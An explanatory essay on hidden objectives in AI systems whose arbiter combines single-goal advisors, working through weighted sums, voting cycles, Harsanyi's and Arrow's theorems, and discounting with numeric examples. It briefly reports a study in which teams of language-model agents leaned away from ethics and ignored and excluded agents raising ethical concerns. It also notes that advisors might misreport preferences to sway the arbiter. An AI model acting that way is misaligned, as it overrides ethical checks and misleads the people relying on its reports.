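# Hidden objectives in AI systems that arbitrate between single-goal advisors

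## What it means for a group of advisors to have an objective

Some AI systems contain several *advisors*, components that each score, rank or propose actions by a single goal, such as safety, cost or speed. When the advisors conflict, another component, the *arbiter*, picks the action. The arbiter can be a formula, a planning program or a language model acting as manager. The procedure it follows (a weighted sum, a vote, a veto, a fixed order of priority) is the *arbitration rule*. This rule determines how much of one goal the system gives up for another. Often no one has chosen that amount or even worked it out, so a system can act on values that nobody wrote down, even though each of its parts has a plainly stated goal.

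Designers split goals between components for practical reasons. One is the size of the task. The term "advisor" comes from *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017) by Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, which divided a single learning task among several learners. Its test game, a Pac-Man variant on an 11-by-11 maze, has about 10²⁸ possible states, but an advisor that handles one part of the game can use a far smaller description of it. Another reason is that different companies may make the components. In Open RAN, an architecture that lets mobile-network operators mix equipment and software from different suppliers, small control programs called xApps tune the radio network. *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (2025), by Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh, explains that xApps arrive trained and tested, that operators cannot modify them, and that it is hard to predict which ones will run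 together. One xApp may switch off radio units to save energy while another needs those units to meet demand for bandwidth.

The essay *On heterogeneous objectives* adds a reason that applies even to a single developer with unlimited computing power. People cannot give concrete feedback on "what we care about" that would train a machine-learning system, so they train the parts on things they can measure. For example, a self-driving car has components for vision, control and route planning, but no precise definition anywhere of driving well.

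### Three plans and three rules

Suppose a safety advisor, a cost advisor and a speed advisor each give the same three plans a score out of 10. Higher scores are better, so a 9 for cost means a cheap plan.

| Plan | Safety | Cost | Speed | Plain sum | Lowest score | Sum with safety tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 3 | 14 | 2 | 32 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 5 | 16 | 5 | 26 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 9 | 19 | 1 | 21 |

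With the same nine scores, the arbiter's choice depends on its rule. If it adds up each plan's scores, it picks C, the cheap, fast and dangerous plan. If it chooses the plan with the highest minimum score, it picks B, which scores at least 5 on every goal. If it puts safety first and uses cost and speed only to break ties, it picks A.

Now suppose the safety advisor's developer marks plans out of 30. The safety scores become 27 for A, 15 for B and 3 for C, in the same order and proportions as before. But the plain sum now favors A, so the system picks the safest plan instead of the least safe, even though no one changed the arbiter. The choice switches from C to A when a point on the original safety scale counts for more than 1.625 points of cost or speed. As long as cost and speed count equally, no weight on safety makes B the winner.

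Each change alters the *exchange rate*, meaning how much of one goal the system gives up for a unit of another. In the original sum, one point of safety trades for one point of cost. After the safety scores are tripled, one original point of safety trades for three points of cost. Under safety-first priority, no saving makes up for any loss of safety. The worst-score rule has no fixed rate, since it counts only improvements to a plan's lowest score.

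Adding scores therefore makes sense only on *comparable scales*, where a point on one advisor's scale means as much as a point on another's. The worst-score rule also depends on the scales, but the effect is easy to get backwards. Dividing the safety scores by three moves the system toward the safer plan, changing its choice from B to A, because B's lowest score becomes 1.67, for safety, while A's is still 2, for cost. Rescaling doesn't affect safety-first priority, which uses only the order of the scores.

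Engineers mix such rules. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) simulates a controller for four xApps that manage handovers between cells, load, coverage and energy. When two of them clash, the controller can cancel an action, weaken it, replace it by priority, or compute a compromise with one of three bargaining formulas, one of which is egalitarian, similar to the worst-score rule. It selects the method for each conflict by estimating costs and benefits. How much a loss on one performance measure counts against a loss on another depends on importance weights that the operator assigns and on a coefficient that sets how strongly those weights matter. An automated random search over 24 candidate settings produced the coefficient's value, 0.40. In about four conflicts out of five, the controller held off or did nothing, and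 this default, though hardly designed by anyone, is also an arbitration rule, since it leaves the network with whatever the clashing xApps jointly produce.

### One objective, a shifting one, or none

A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. On the simplest kind of scale, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* calls ordinal, only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 50, 51 represent the same ranking. Adding utilities requires a scale on which the sizes of the gaps between numbers also matter. The *effective objective* of a system is the single ranking of outcomes, if there is one, that the whole system's choices maximize.

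Each rule in the example has an effective objective. For the plain sum, it is the ranking C, B, A, which happens to match the rankings of the cost and speed advisors. If we add a fourth plan, D, with scores of 8 for safety, 5 for cost and 4 for speed, its total of 17 puts it second. The cost and speed advisors both rank D third, and the safety advisor ranks C last, so the new order, C, D, B, A, matches no advisor's ranking. If no designer stated it either, it is a *hidden objective*.

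A *reward* is the number a learning system receives after an action, and such systems normally aim for a high total. The *discount factor*, normally between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. At 0.9, a reward of 10 that is two steps away counts as 8.1 now. Laroche and colleagues give each advisor its own reward and point out that, if the advisors share a discount factor, a weighted sum of their rewards produces the same weighted sum of their long-run totals. If safety instead uses 0.9 and speed uses 0.5, equal rewards count equally today, but two steps ahead safety counts for 0.81 and speed for 0.25, a ratio of more than three to one.

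One ranking accounts for all of a system's choices from a finite set of options if and only if those choices meet two conditions, which Dean (2015) sets out in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*. First, if the system chooses an option from a menu, it must still choose that option when others are removed. Second, if it treats two options as joint best on a menu, it must not choose one without the other when more options are added. The test assumes we know the system's choices from every possible menu. For 20 plans there are over a million menus, but Dean notes that menus of two and three options are enough, and there are only 1,330 of those.

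Many systems would pass this test only while conditions stay the same. Cinemre and colleagues propose a scheduler that activates different xApps depending on the state of the network and the performance measure the user has named as the target. A single ranking may fit the scheduler's choices in any one setting, but the ranking changes with the setting. Mismatched discount factors similarly make the ranking depend on delay.

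Other systems have no overall ranking. For example, an arbiter might hold a majority vote on each pair of three new plans, again scored for safety, cost and speed: P (9, 1, 5), Q (5, 9, 1) and R (1, 5, 9). P beats Q on safety and speed, Q beats R on safety and cost, and R beats P on cost and speed. Each advisor is consistent, but the system's preferences form a cycle. If the system must choose one plan, the order of the votes decides which. R wins if the first vote is P against Q, P wins if it is Q against R, and Q wins if it is R against P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a stamp collector with such preferences can go on paying a dealer ten cents a time to swap the same three stamps forever. Arrow's theorem shows that such cycles are a general problem for rules that use only rankings, whereas Harsanyi's theorem gives conditions under which a group's objective must be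 a weighted sum.

Whether some blend of the advisors' goals is the normal case remains a matter of dispute. *On heterogeneous objectives* lays out an argument that it is. If one part of a system optimizes for X and another for Y, and the two can communicate and agree on a policy, they should end up pursuing some compromise between X and Y, with the terms depending on how they bargain. The essay itself is not convinced. Standard training by small corrections, it argues, gives a component no incentive to sacrifice its own task for influence elsewhere, and without such incentives there may be no bargain. It also concedes that a theory of how several optimization pressures combine does not yet exist. (Organization theorists, who describe the firm as a coalition of people with conflicting goals, have a parallel dispute.)

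### Why some function always fits

The test above assumes that plan P is the same outcome whatever other options are available. Without that assumption, the question becomes trivial because an objective always exists. We can define a function over the system's whole history that assigns 1 to each action it took in the circumstances and 0 to every alternative. The system maximizes this function perfectly, whatever it did. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the point with a creature that only twitches. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs it, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's argument is that maximizing a utility function does not make a system goal-directed, since any behavior maximizes some utility function and not all behavior is goal-directed. The comment accepts the logic but objects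 that the argument misses an important connection between coherent choice and goals. Dean describes a simpler way to get the same trivial result. If the chooser can be indifferent between all options, any choice counts as one of the best.

Redescribing outcomes is sometimes fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in the basket but would take it if an orange lay beside it. Her choices break the first of Dean's conditions, but an observer can reasonably repair the ranking by treating "the last apple" as a different outcome from "an apple". Doing the same for the voting arbiter, by treating P-when-the-rival-is-Q and P-when-the-rival-is-R as separate outcomes, produces a function that only lists past choices and predicts nothing about the next one. The useful question is whether a simple function over outcomes fits the choices,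 and how well.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to score this. It models how a system pursuing a candidate utility function would behave at each level of competence, assuming its choices are as random as that level allows. The score is how much better the closest of these models predicts the system's actual choices than random guessing does. In the paper's example, a mouse finds cheese to its left or right with equal probability. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way decision. One that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. Multiplying the utility function by a constant doesn't change the score, which is useful given the earlier problem with the tripled safety scale. Oddly, a mouse that always flees the cheese also scores 0.69.

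Someone still has to choose the candidate functions. If every function over histories is allowed, any system without randomness gets the highest score. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That may be right about goals in general, but a system of advisors requires less, and an observer can meet much of that requirement by fixing the list of outcomes in advance and testing the fitted function on choices that were not used to fit it.

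Language models, which increasingly serve as arbiters, have had mixed results on such tests. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings fitted to the pairwise choices of seven models predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for amounts, such as what a person would pay for a given flight or apartment, and found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. The two studies covered different topics, so their results are not directly comparable, but they can both be true. A model may choose consistently between two options while giving inconsistent answers about how much better one is than the other, and exchange rates depend on those amounts.

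### A lean is less than an objective

Much of what researchers can measure in teams of AI agents is not enough to establish a ranking. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of language-model agents with different roles that exchange messages and work toward a common goal. On consulting tasks, teams built from Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.55 higher on business value than the same model alone, and 0.48 lower on ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. With the later Opus 4.5, those gaps shrank to 0.06 and 0.05, though the gap persisted in a news-recommendation task. Results like these establish a lean, meaning that the group goes further toward one goal than a lone agent does, but they don't show how much of one goal the group would give up to gain more of another.

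The three plans show that a team's lean doesn't determine which rule it uses to choose. Suppose a lone agent picks B and a team picks C, so the team leans toward cost and speed and away from safety. The team could be using a plain sum of the scores, a majority vote, a cost-first priority, or a sum that omits the safety scores, since all four would select C. A new plan, E, with 10 for safety and 8 each for cost and speed, would separate the plain sum from the other rules. The plain sum selects E, by 26 points to 19. The other three still select C, which scores nine points lower than E on safety and one point higher on each of cost and speed.

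In real teams, some scores may be missing. Shen and colleagues found in their transcripts that colleagues absorbed in narrower tasks ignored emails from agents who raised ethical concerns, then left those agents off later emails. A team with that fault may score low on ethics without having a stable rate at which it trades ethics for business.

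## Theorems on adding up advisors' scores

Under conditions that look mild, a weighted sum is the only way to combine several objectives into one. The economist John Harsanyi proved this for people and society in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, note that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the summing of well-being for granted. Harsanyi's proof supplied the missing argument. It applies equally to advisors and an arbiter, because the mathematics doesn't require the members of the group to be people.

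The theorem concerns *lotteries*, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. An agent maximizes expected utility if it ranks lotteries by their average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent does this exactly when its preferences satisfy a few axioms. The agent must be able to rank any two lotteries, and its rankings must not form cycles. Its preference between two lotteries must not change when the same third lottery is mixed into both in the same proportion (independence). And no outcome may be so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else (continuity).

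Harsanyi's theorem then assumes that every advisor maximizes expected utility, that the system does too, and that the system is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every advisor is. It follows that the system's utility U is a weighted sum of the advisors' utilities u₁ to uₙ, plus a constant:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c

These assumptions allow zero or negative weights. The more demanding *Pareto condition* requires the system to prefer an option whenever every advisor prefers it. A strong form also requires the system to prefer an option when at least one advisor prefers it and the rest are indifferent, and this yields positive weights.

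A small example shows why the theorem holds. Here are the utilities that a safety advisor, a cost advisor, and a system that meets the conditions assign to four plans.

| Plan | Safety | Cost | System | Lowest advisor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 8 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| L | 2 | 9 | 20 | 2 |
| M | 7 | 3 | 13 | 3 |
| N | 3 | 7 | 17 | 3 |

A coin toss between K and L gives each advisor an average score of 5, and so does a coin toss between M and N. Both advisors are indifferent between the two tosses, so the system must be too, and its utilities for K and L must have the same total as its utilities for M and N. If its utilities are 10 for K, 20 for L and 13 for M, its utility for N must therefore be 17. Two weights and a constant can match any three utilities for K, L and M. In this case, a weight of 1 on safety, a weight of 2 on cost and a constant of 0 match all three, and they also give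 17 for N.

The general proof in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) works the same way. It sets aside, one at a time, the options whose utilities follow from those of the others, until the utilities of the remaining options could take any values. Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, which later writers repaired. One repair, in *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985), uses a short geometric argument.

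### What the weights leave open

The theorem shows that weights exist but cannot determine what they should be, because a utility function of this kind has no natural unit. As with the tripled safety scores in the earlier example, changing the unit can alter the system's choices unless the weight changes to match, so even a designer who sets all the weights to 1 has chosen a scale.

Peitler and Schlag give an example in which the better pricing depends on how we measure each group's benefit. A seller can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. Separate prices leave students with a surplus (the value they get beyond what they pay) of $10,000 and adults with $61,250. The single price leaves them with $2,500 and $80,000. In dollars, the single price gives the higher total, $82,500 compared with $71,250. We can instead measure each group's surplus as a share of the most it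 could get, which is its surplus at a price of zero. Separate prices then give 0.25 to each group, while the single price gives about 0.06 to students and 0.33 to adults. If the groups are the same size, separate prices now give the higher total, 0.50 compared with 0.39.

Their paper derives two general ways to put utilities on comparable scales. Both set each member's worst option to 0 and best option to 1, then add the scores with equal weights. One takes the worst and best from the current menu, the other from everything that could ever be on a menu. The first method makes the exchange rate depend on the menu, though it may be convenient for an AI system because the arbiter needs only the current options. With the four plans above, the system selects M, with a total score of 1.08. If we add a useless plan, with 0 for safety and 1 for cost, the range of safety scores widens, each point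 of safety counts for less, and the system switches to L. Removing the useless plan switches it back to M, so the system fails the first of the two conditions for having a single ranking. The second method avoids this, but someone has to decide in advance how bad the worst conceivable safety failure is.

### Compromises that no weights reach

Suppose there are only three plans: F scores 10 for safety and 0 for cost, G scores 0 and 10, and H scores 4 for both. H is *efficient*, or Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other plan improves one advisor's score without lowering another's. Yet H never has the highest weighted sum, because if the weights add up to 1, H always gets 4 while F or G gets at least 5.

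The trouble is the shape of the set of options. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. On a chart of safety against cost, H lies in a dent below the line from F to G, and a weighted sum skips over dents. (Plan B in the earlier three-plan example sat in such a dent, as long as cost and speed counted equally.)

Randomizing removes the dent, because a coin toss between F and G gives each advisor an average of 5, which is better than H for both. Critch and Russell use this fact in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), in a lemma about *policies*, which are plans for what to do in every situation. If a system can choose among its policies at random, the set of average results is convex, and each efficient policy maximizes some weighted sum. The dent doesn't affect Harsanyi's theorem either, because the theorem assumes that lotteries are available and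 that only averages matter.

That average may matter little for a system that acts only once, since the coin toss leaves either safety or cost with a score of 0. Maximizing a weighted sum also doesn't require the toss. With equal weights, F, G and every mixture of the two have the same weighted sum, and with a weight of 0.51 on safety, the system picks F. An engineer who adjusts the weights to find a moderate plan will see the system jump from one extreme to the other.

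The rule that maximizes the lowest score would pick H, but *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) argues that an engineer can't get the same behavior by writing a better reward for a standard learning system. The paper proves a version of Harsanyi's theorem for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The theorem concerns *Markovian* rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. A single Markovian reward can reproduce how an arbitration rule ranks all policies only if the rule is a weighted sum of the advisors' rewards. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes a strict order of priority, the lowest-score rule, counting how many goals reach a threshold, and maximizing one goal once another has reached its threshold.

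Strict priority is excluded because policies can mix actions in any proportion. The difference in safety between two policies can then be as small as we like, so no finite weight on safety always outweighs the saving in cost. On a short list of plans, a large enough weight on safety does give the same result as putting safety first. Skalse and Abate offer a different intuition for the lowest-score rule. If an agent can repeatedly earn a point for either of two goals, the best next action depends on which goal is behind, and a Markovian reward can't depend on that history.

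### Advisors with different patience

Even when a weighted sum is right at each moment, it can go wrong over time. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates this with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play pays 0.5 on the day and has a discount factor of 0.5. Work pays 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds up the two discounted totals:

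| Plan | Calculation | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 | 3.20 |
| Play two days, then work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3.00 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. Today, the agent values playing tomorrow at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working tomorrow at slightly more, 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. When tomorrow comes, it compares 0.5 for play with 0.3 for work and plays again. If it decides afresh every day, it plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans by its own scoring. It also behaves exactly like an agent that cares only about play, so anyone inferring weights from its choices would conclude that work has zero weight, although the designer weighted the two goals equally.

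Pitis proves that the problem is general. Suppose we require the advisors and the system to maximize expected utility and to be *dynamically consistent*, meaning that their preferences today about what to do tomorrow match their preferences when tomorrow arrives. Suppose we also require that the system is indifferent whenever all advisors are, that every advisor has some influence, and that the rule works for any set of advisors, including those with different discount factors. Then no system whose preferences depend only on the present state can meet all these requirements.

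The proof calculates one quantity in two ways. Take two policies that start with the same action and differ only afterwards. Let D₁ and D₂ be how much the two futures will differ in value tomorrow according to the first and second advisors. Let γ₁ and γ₂ be the advisors' discount factors, and γ the system's.

- Adding up the advisors' values today gives a difference of w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂.
- Adding them up tomorrow, then discounting to today, gives γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).

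Dynamic consistency makes these equal. For two futures between which the second advisor is indifferent and the first is not, D₂ is zero and the equation reduces to γ₁ = γ. For two futures between which only the first advisor is indifferent, it reduces to γ₂ = γ. The system's discount factor γ therefore has to equal both γ₁ and γ₂, which is impossible if they differ. In the example, it would have to be both 0.5 and 0.9.

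One way to avoid this problem is to give all the advisors the same discount factor. Pitis instead proposes letting the weights depend on the past, with the system multiplying each advisor's weight by that advisor's discount factor after each step. If the weights start out equal, play has a weight of 0.5 on the second day and work has 0.9. The agent then compares 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, just as it did when it made the plan, and goes to work. The system needs to store only one extra number per advisor. The theorem determines only the ratio of the weights, not the system's own discount factor.

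The drawback of this remedy is that the agent follows its first-day preferences forever. After ten days, play has about 0.3% of its original weight relative to work. Pitis therefore also suggests blending the stored weights with fresh ones at each step, so that the original plan gradually loses influence. In a variant of the example, the agent's tastes shift over the first ten days toward playing once every ten days. When the stored weights make up 90% of the blend, the agent plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every ten days. Judged by the first day's preferences, this schedule is worth 3.105, about 3% below the maximum of 3.200.

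Advisors can disagree in this way even if they want the same thing. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. An expansion would cost each of them $1 million once, and then earn each $6 million a year. Alice, whose discount factor is 2/3, wants to expand at once, while Bob, whose discount factor is 1/3, never wants to. The sum of their discounted payoffs is $13 million if they expand at once, $13.5 million if they never do, and about $14.1 million if they wait exactly two years. A manager who recalculated every year with fresh weights would always find it best to wait two more years, and so would never expand.

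Bahmani and colleagues show that the best strategy for such a sum needs no memory beyond a count of the steps so far, and that a computer can find it efficiently unless some discount factors are extremely close together. Requiring a strategy with no memory at all, not even that count, gives worse results and makes the problem computationally harder. They also show that after some number of steps the best strategy is the one the most patient party wants, with the others only breaking ties. In a system of advisors, whoever sets the discount factors therefore also decides which goal determines the system's behavior in the long run, whatever the weights.

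### Advisors with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Critch and Russell drop that assumption. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, each of whom gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what color the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

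If the robot always splits the cake, each expects 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet. But a robot that looks at the cake and then maximizes a fixed weighted sum can't follow that policy. With more than two-thirds of the weight on Alice, the robot always gives her the whole cake. With less than one-third, it always gives the whole cake to Bob, and in between it always splits the cake. At each boundary two of these choices tie, but neither tie lets the robot give the whole cake to Alice for one color and to Bob for the other.

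An efficient policy must instead evaluate each party's prospects using that party's own beliefs, and multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that party had assigned to what the robot has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the ratio of their weights becomes 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27 and splitting it scores 20, so she gets all of it. As observations accumulate, priority keeps shifting toward whoever predicts better. If both parties hold the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, and the policy maximizes Harsanyi's fixed sum as a special case.

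Advisors built by different companies may well use different forecasting models. Suppose a car's safety advisor predicts icy roads and its speed advisor predicts dry ones. An efficient policy in this sense would give more weight to safety after the car encountered ice, including in decisions that have nothing to do with ice. This shift would look like a change of values, even if no designer intended it.

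Designers may not want this kind of efficiency. The cake bet looks good only because Alice and Bob each use their own probabilities. It always produces a total utility of 30, while splitting the cake produces 40. A robot that assigned equal probability to both colors would calculate an expected utility of 15 for each of them from the bet, less than the 20 each would get from half the cake. Pitis concludes that designers should try to unify the probabilities when the system has more information than those it serves. That seems right for advisors, which are parts of a machine, so designers have no obligation to preserve their separate probabilities. The argument for shifting weights is stronger when the parties are companies or countries that would otherwise refuse to share a system, the case Critch and Russell mainly had in mind.

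### Disputes over the axioms

One objection to unanimous indifference is that it ignores balance between the goals. In the table of four plans, a coin toss between K and L gives each advisor the same average score as a toss between M and N, so the system has to be indifferent. But the first toss always ends with a score of 1 or 2 on one of the goals, while the second never leaves either goal below 3. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, grants that anyone who thinks equality of well-being matters in itself has a principled reason to reject conditions of this kind. A defender can answer that if a safety score of 1 is a disaster, the safety advisor's utilities should already reflect that. This answer works only when the harm belongs to a single goal, because no single advisor's utilities can reflect harm that comes from a combination of low scores.

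If a system violates the condition only slightly, the result still holds approximately. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2025) proves that if a system never goes against its unanimous advisors by more than ε on its own utility scale, its utility stays within ε/2 of a weighted sum of their scores. For example, suppose a system's utility for each of the four plans is the plan's lowest score. It prefers the M–N toss to the K–L toss by 1.5 points, and its utilities are within 0.75 of a weighted sum, namely half of each plan's total score minus 2.75. Even so, the system prefers M and N, while the weighted sum is highest for L.

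A second objection concerns the axioms of expected utility. Instead of looking at the lowest score in each outcome, a system might average each advisor's scores across outcomes and look at the lowest average. The K–L toss then scores 5, more than either K (1) or L (2), so the system would choose the toss over either plan. An expected-utility maximizer never prefers a toss to both of its outcomes. Yet when two people want the same indivisible thing, tossing a coin seems fairer than handing it to one of them. Greaves lists Peter Diamond and Amartya Sen among those who doubt that the axioms suit a ranking of what is best overall. Harsanyi replied in a 1975 article, asking in its title whether welfare economists had a special exemption from rationality. The objection is weaker for most advisors than for people, since an advisor for fuel cost isn't owed a fair chance.

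Reinforcement learning researchers use both versions, applying a non-linear formula either to average results or to each outcome before averaging. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) argue in *It's a matter of timescale* that neither is enough, because a single problem can have non-linear effects on several timescales at once. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), another recent extension, relaxes the assumption that everyone can rank everything and studies how to combine preferences when people may withhold judgment.

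The longest dispute is about what the theorem adds up. Sen and John Weymark object that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility measures how someone ranks lotteries, not necessarily how well off they are. The square root of that utility, like any other increasing function of it, ranks sure outcomes in the same order, and nothing in the theorem shows that the utility measures well-being and its square root doesn't. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory supplied one, so Harsanyi was free to choose this one, and the dispute is about the meaning of a word. She accepts a separate criticism, that Harsanyi established at most a weighted sum and not the equal weights utilitarians want.

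The first criticism matters in practice for AI systems because an advisor's scores are numbers in a program and may not be utilities in the required sense. If a safety advisor rates a guaranteed score of 4 as good as a coin toss between scores of 9 and 1, its utility could be the square root of its score, since the square root of 4 is the average of the square roots of 9 and 1. The theorem would then support adding the square roots. An arbiter that added the raw scores instead would accept gambles with safety that the safety advisor rejects.

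## Theorems on votes, vetoes and divided authority

An arbiter can avoid the question of what an advisor's scores measure by using only the order in which each advisor ranks the options. Tripling the safety scores, or taking their square roots, then makes no difference. But using only rankings creates other problems, which economists and political scientists study in social choice theory.

### Majority votes and the agenda

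In the earlier voting example, safety ranks three plans in the order P, Q, R, cost ranks them Q, R, P, and speed ranks them R, P, Q. The plan that enters the voting last always wins, so a program that compares plans in alphabetical order picks R, and renaming the plans might change its choice.

The agenda can even lead the system to choose a plan that every advisor ranks below another plan on the list. Let T be a copy of R with a small flaw, so that each advisor ranks T just below R.

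| Advisor | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | P | Q | R | T |
| Cost | Q | R | T | P |
| Speed | R | T | P | Q |

Suppose the arbiter first compares R with Q, and Q wins with the votes of the safety and cost advisors. P then beats Q with the votes of safety and speed, and T beats P with the votes of cost and speed. The system ends up with T, the flawed copy, although all three advisors prefer the original, R. This violates the Pareto condition, so no weighted sum with positive weights, the form Harsanyi's theorem requires, could produce the choice.

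If each of three advisors is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings of three plans, 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, or about 5.6%. With four plans, the chance that no plan beats all the others is 11.1%. Real advisors' rankings aren't random, and some patterns of preference rule out cycles. In the first example, plans A, B and C ran along a line from safe to cheap. If every advisor likes plans less the further they lie from its favorite in either direction along such a line, majority votes among three advisors never form a cycle. Doyle and Wellman (1991), in *Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories*, doubt that this special case helps much when a system must combine many different criteria.

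### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. His theorem concerns rules that turn several rankings into one ranking, with ties allowed. For advisors and an arbiter, the conditions are:

- The rule works for any combination of rankings, and the resulting ranking has no cycles.
- The rule meets the Pareto condition.
- The system's order of two options depends only on how the advisors rank those two (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*).
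- No advisor is a *dictator*, whose preferences the system adopts whatever the others prefer.

With at least two advisors and three options, no rule meets all four conditions.

The proof shows that the power to settle disputes always shrinks to a single advisor. Suppose that safety and cost, whenever they agree, can overrule speed. In the P, Q, R example, both rank Q above R, so the system must as well. Now consider P and R. If the system ranks P above R, it has sided with safety alone, because cost and speed both prefer R. If it doesn't, then R is at least level with P, and since Q is above R, Q is also above P. In that case the system has sided with cost alone, because safety and speed both prefer P. Either way, one advisor has beaten the other two. (The proof can start from all three advisors, who settle any question on which they agree. The same reasoning then shows that either one advisor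 can win alone or some pair can overrule the third.)

An advisor that can overrule the others on one pair of options can overrule them on every pair. Suppose the system ranks plan P above plan R when safety does and the other two advisors disagree. Suppose also that there is a third plan, S, and that safety ranks the three P, R, S, while the other two advisors both put R first. The system still ranks P above R, and it ranks R above S because every advisor does, so it must rank P above S. Since the other two could have ranked P and S in either order, safety alone decides that pair, and by independence it does so whatever anyone thinks of R. Repeating this step gives safety control of every pair.

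Each familiar rule fails at least one condition. Majority voting produces cycles, and safety-first priority makes safety a dictator. Giving up independence may be the mildest choice. *Solomonic Judgment vs Sophists Economists and Calculators* grants that a ranking procedure without independence may favor options with broad, mild support over those a majority strongly prefers, but doesn't find it evidently unsound. Doyle and Wellman point out another drawback, that members of the group can gain by misreporting their preferences. An advisor that learns how to influence the arbiter might do this, though a fixed formula for fuel cost won't.

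An arbiter usually needs only a winner, not a full ranking, but Doyle and Wellman explain that this weaker requirement hardly helps. A rule that picks winners from different sets of options implies a ranking, so the same proofs apply to it.

### Default rules and learning modules

Doyle and Wellman wrote about programs that reason with *default rules*, assumptions a program makes unless it has evidence against them. In a famous example, Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not, so the two rules conflict for Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Each rule in effect ranks possible states of belief, so a program with many rules has to combine many rankings. The paper shows that these combinations are not always well-behaved by constructing six rules that between them express all six orders of three belief states.

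The paper also extends Arrow's theorem to advisors that rank only some of the options. If a rule satisfies the Pareto and independence conditions and settles every conflict within some set of options, one advisor dictates within that set. The rule then follows a fixed order of priority, in which lower advisors only break ties. The alternative is to leave some conflicts unsettled. The paper illustrates the danger of doing so with a hungry donkey that prefers nearby food to distant food and apples to hay. It has hay nearby and apples far away, and if it waits for its two criteria to agree, it starves.

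Under fixed priority, lower advisors can never overrule a higher one, even unanimously. Anyone who adds an advisor must also rank it, which means foreseeing its conflicts with all the others. Doyle and Wellman also describe how people patch a bad decision by adding a new rule at the top. Because the new rule always wins, its conflicts with older rules go unnoticed. A system patched repeatedly in this way could easily have priorities that nobody has examined.

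Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, applied Arrow's theorem to learning agents made of modules, each with its own goal. Each module gives a numerical estimate of the long-run reward from each action. But different programmers may write the modules and choose incompatible scales, as Simpkins and Isbell (2019) explain in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*. Bhat and colleagues want an arbiter whose choice stays the same when someone multiplies one module's estimates by a constant. They add this requirement to Arrow's conditions and conclude that no ideal arbiter exists for three or more actions.

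An exception arises when every score is positive and zero has a fixed meaning. The arbiter can then multiply the scores instead of adding them. For plans A, B and C in the first example, the products are 54, 150 and 81, so B wins. Tripling the safety scores triples all three products, so B still wins. But adding 10 to each safety score makes C the winner. The method also fails if scores can be negative, as they often are when rewards include penalties.

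Bhat and colleagues proposed treating arbitration as scheduling. The arbiter decides which module controls the agent at each moment instead of blending the modules' preferences, and a programmer states the trade-offs between goals explicitly. They described the arbiter as a "benevolent dictator" but didn't specify how it would work. Simpkins and Isbell supplied a method by making the arbiter a learner with its own reward.

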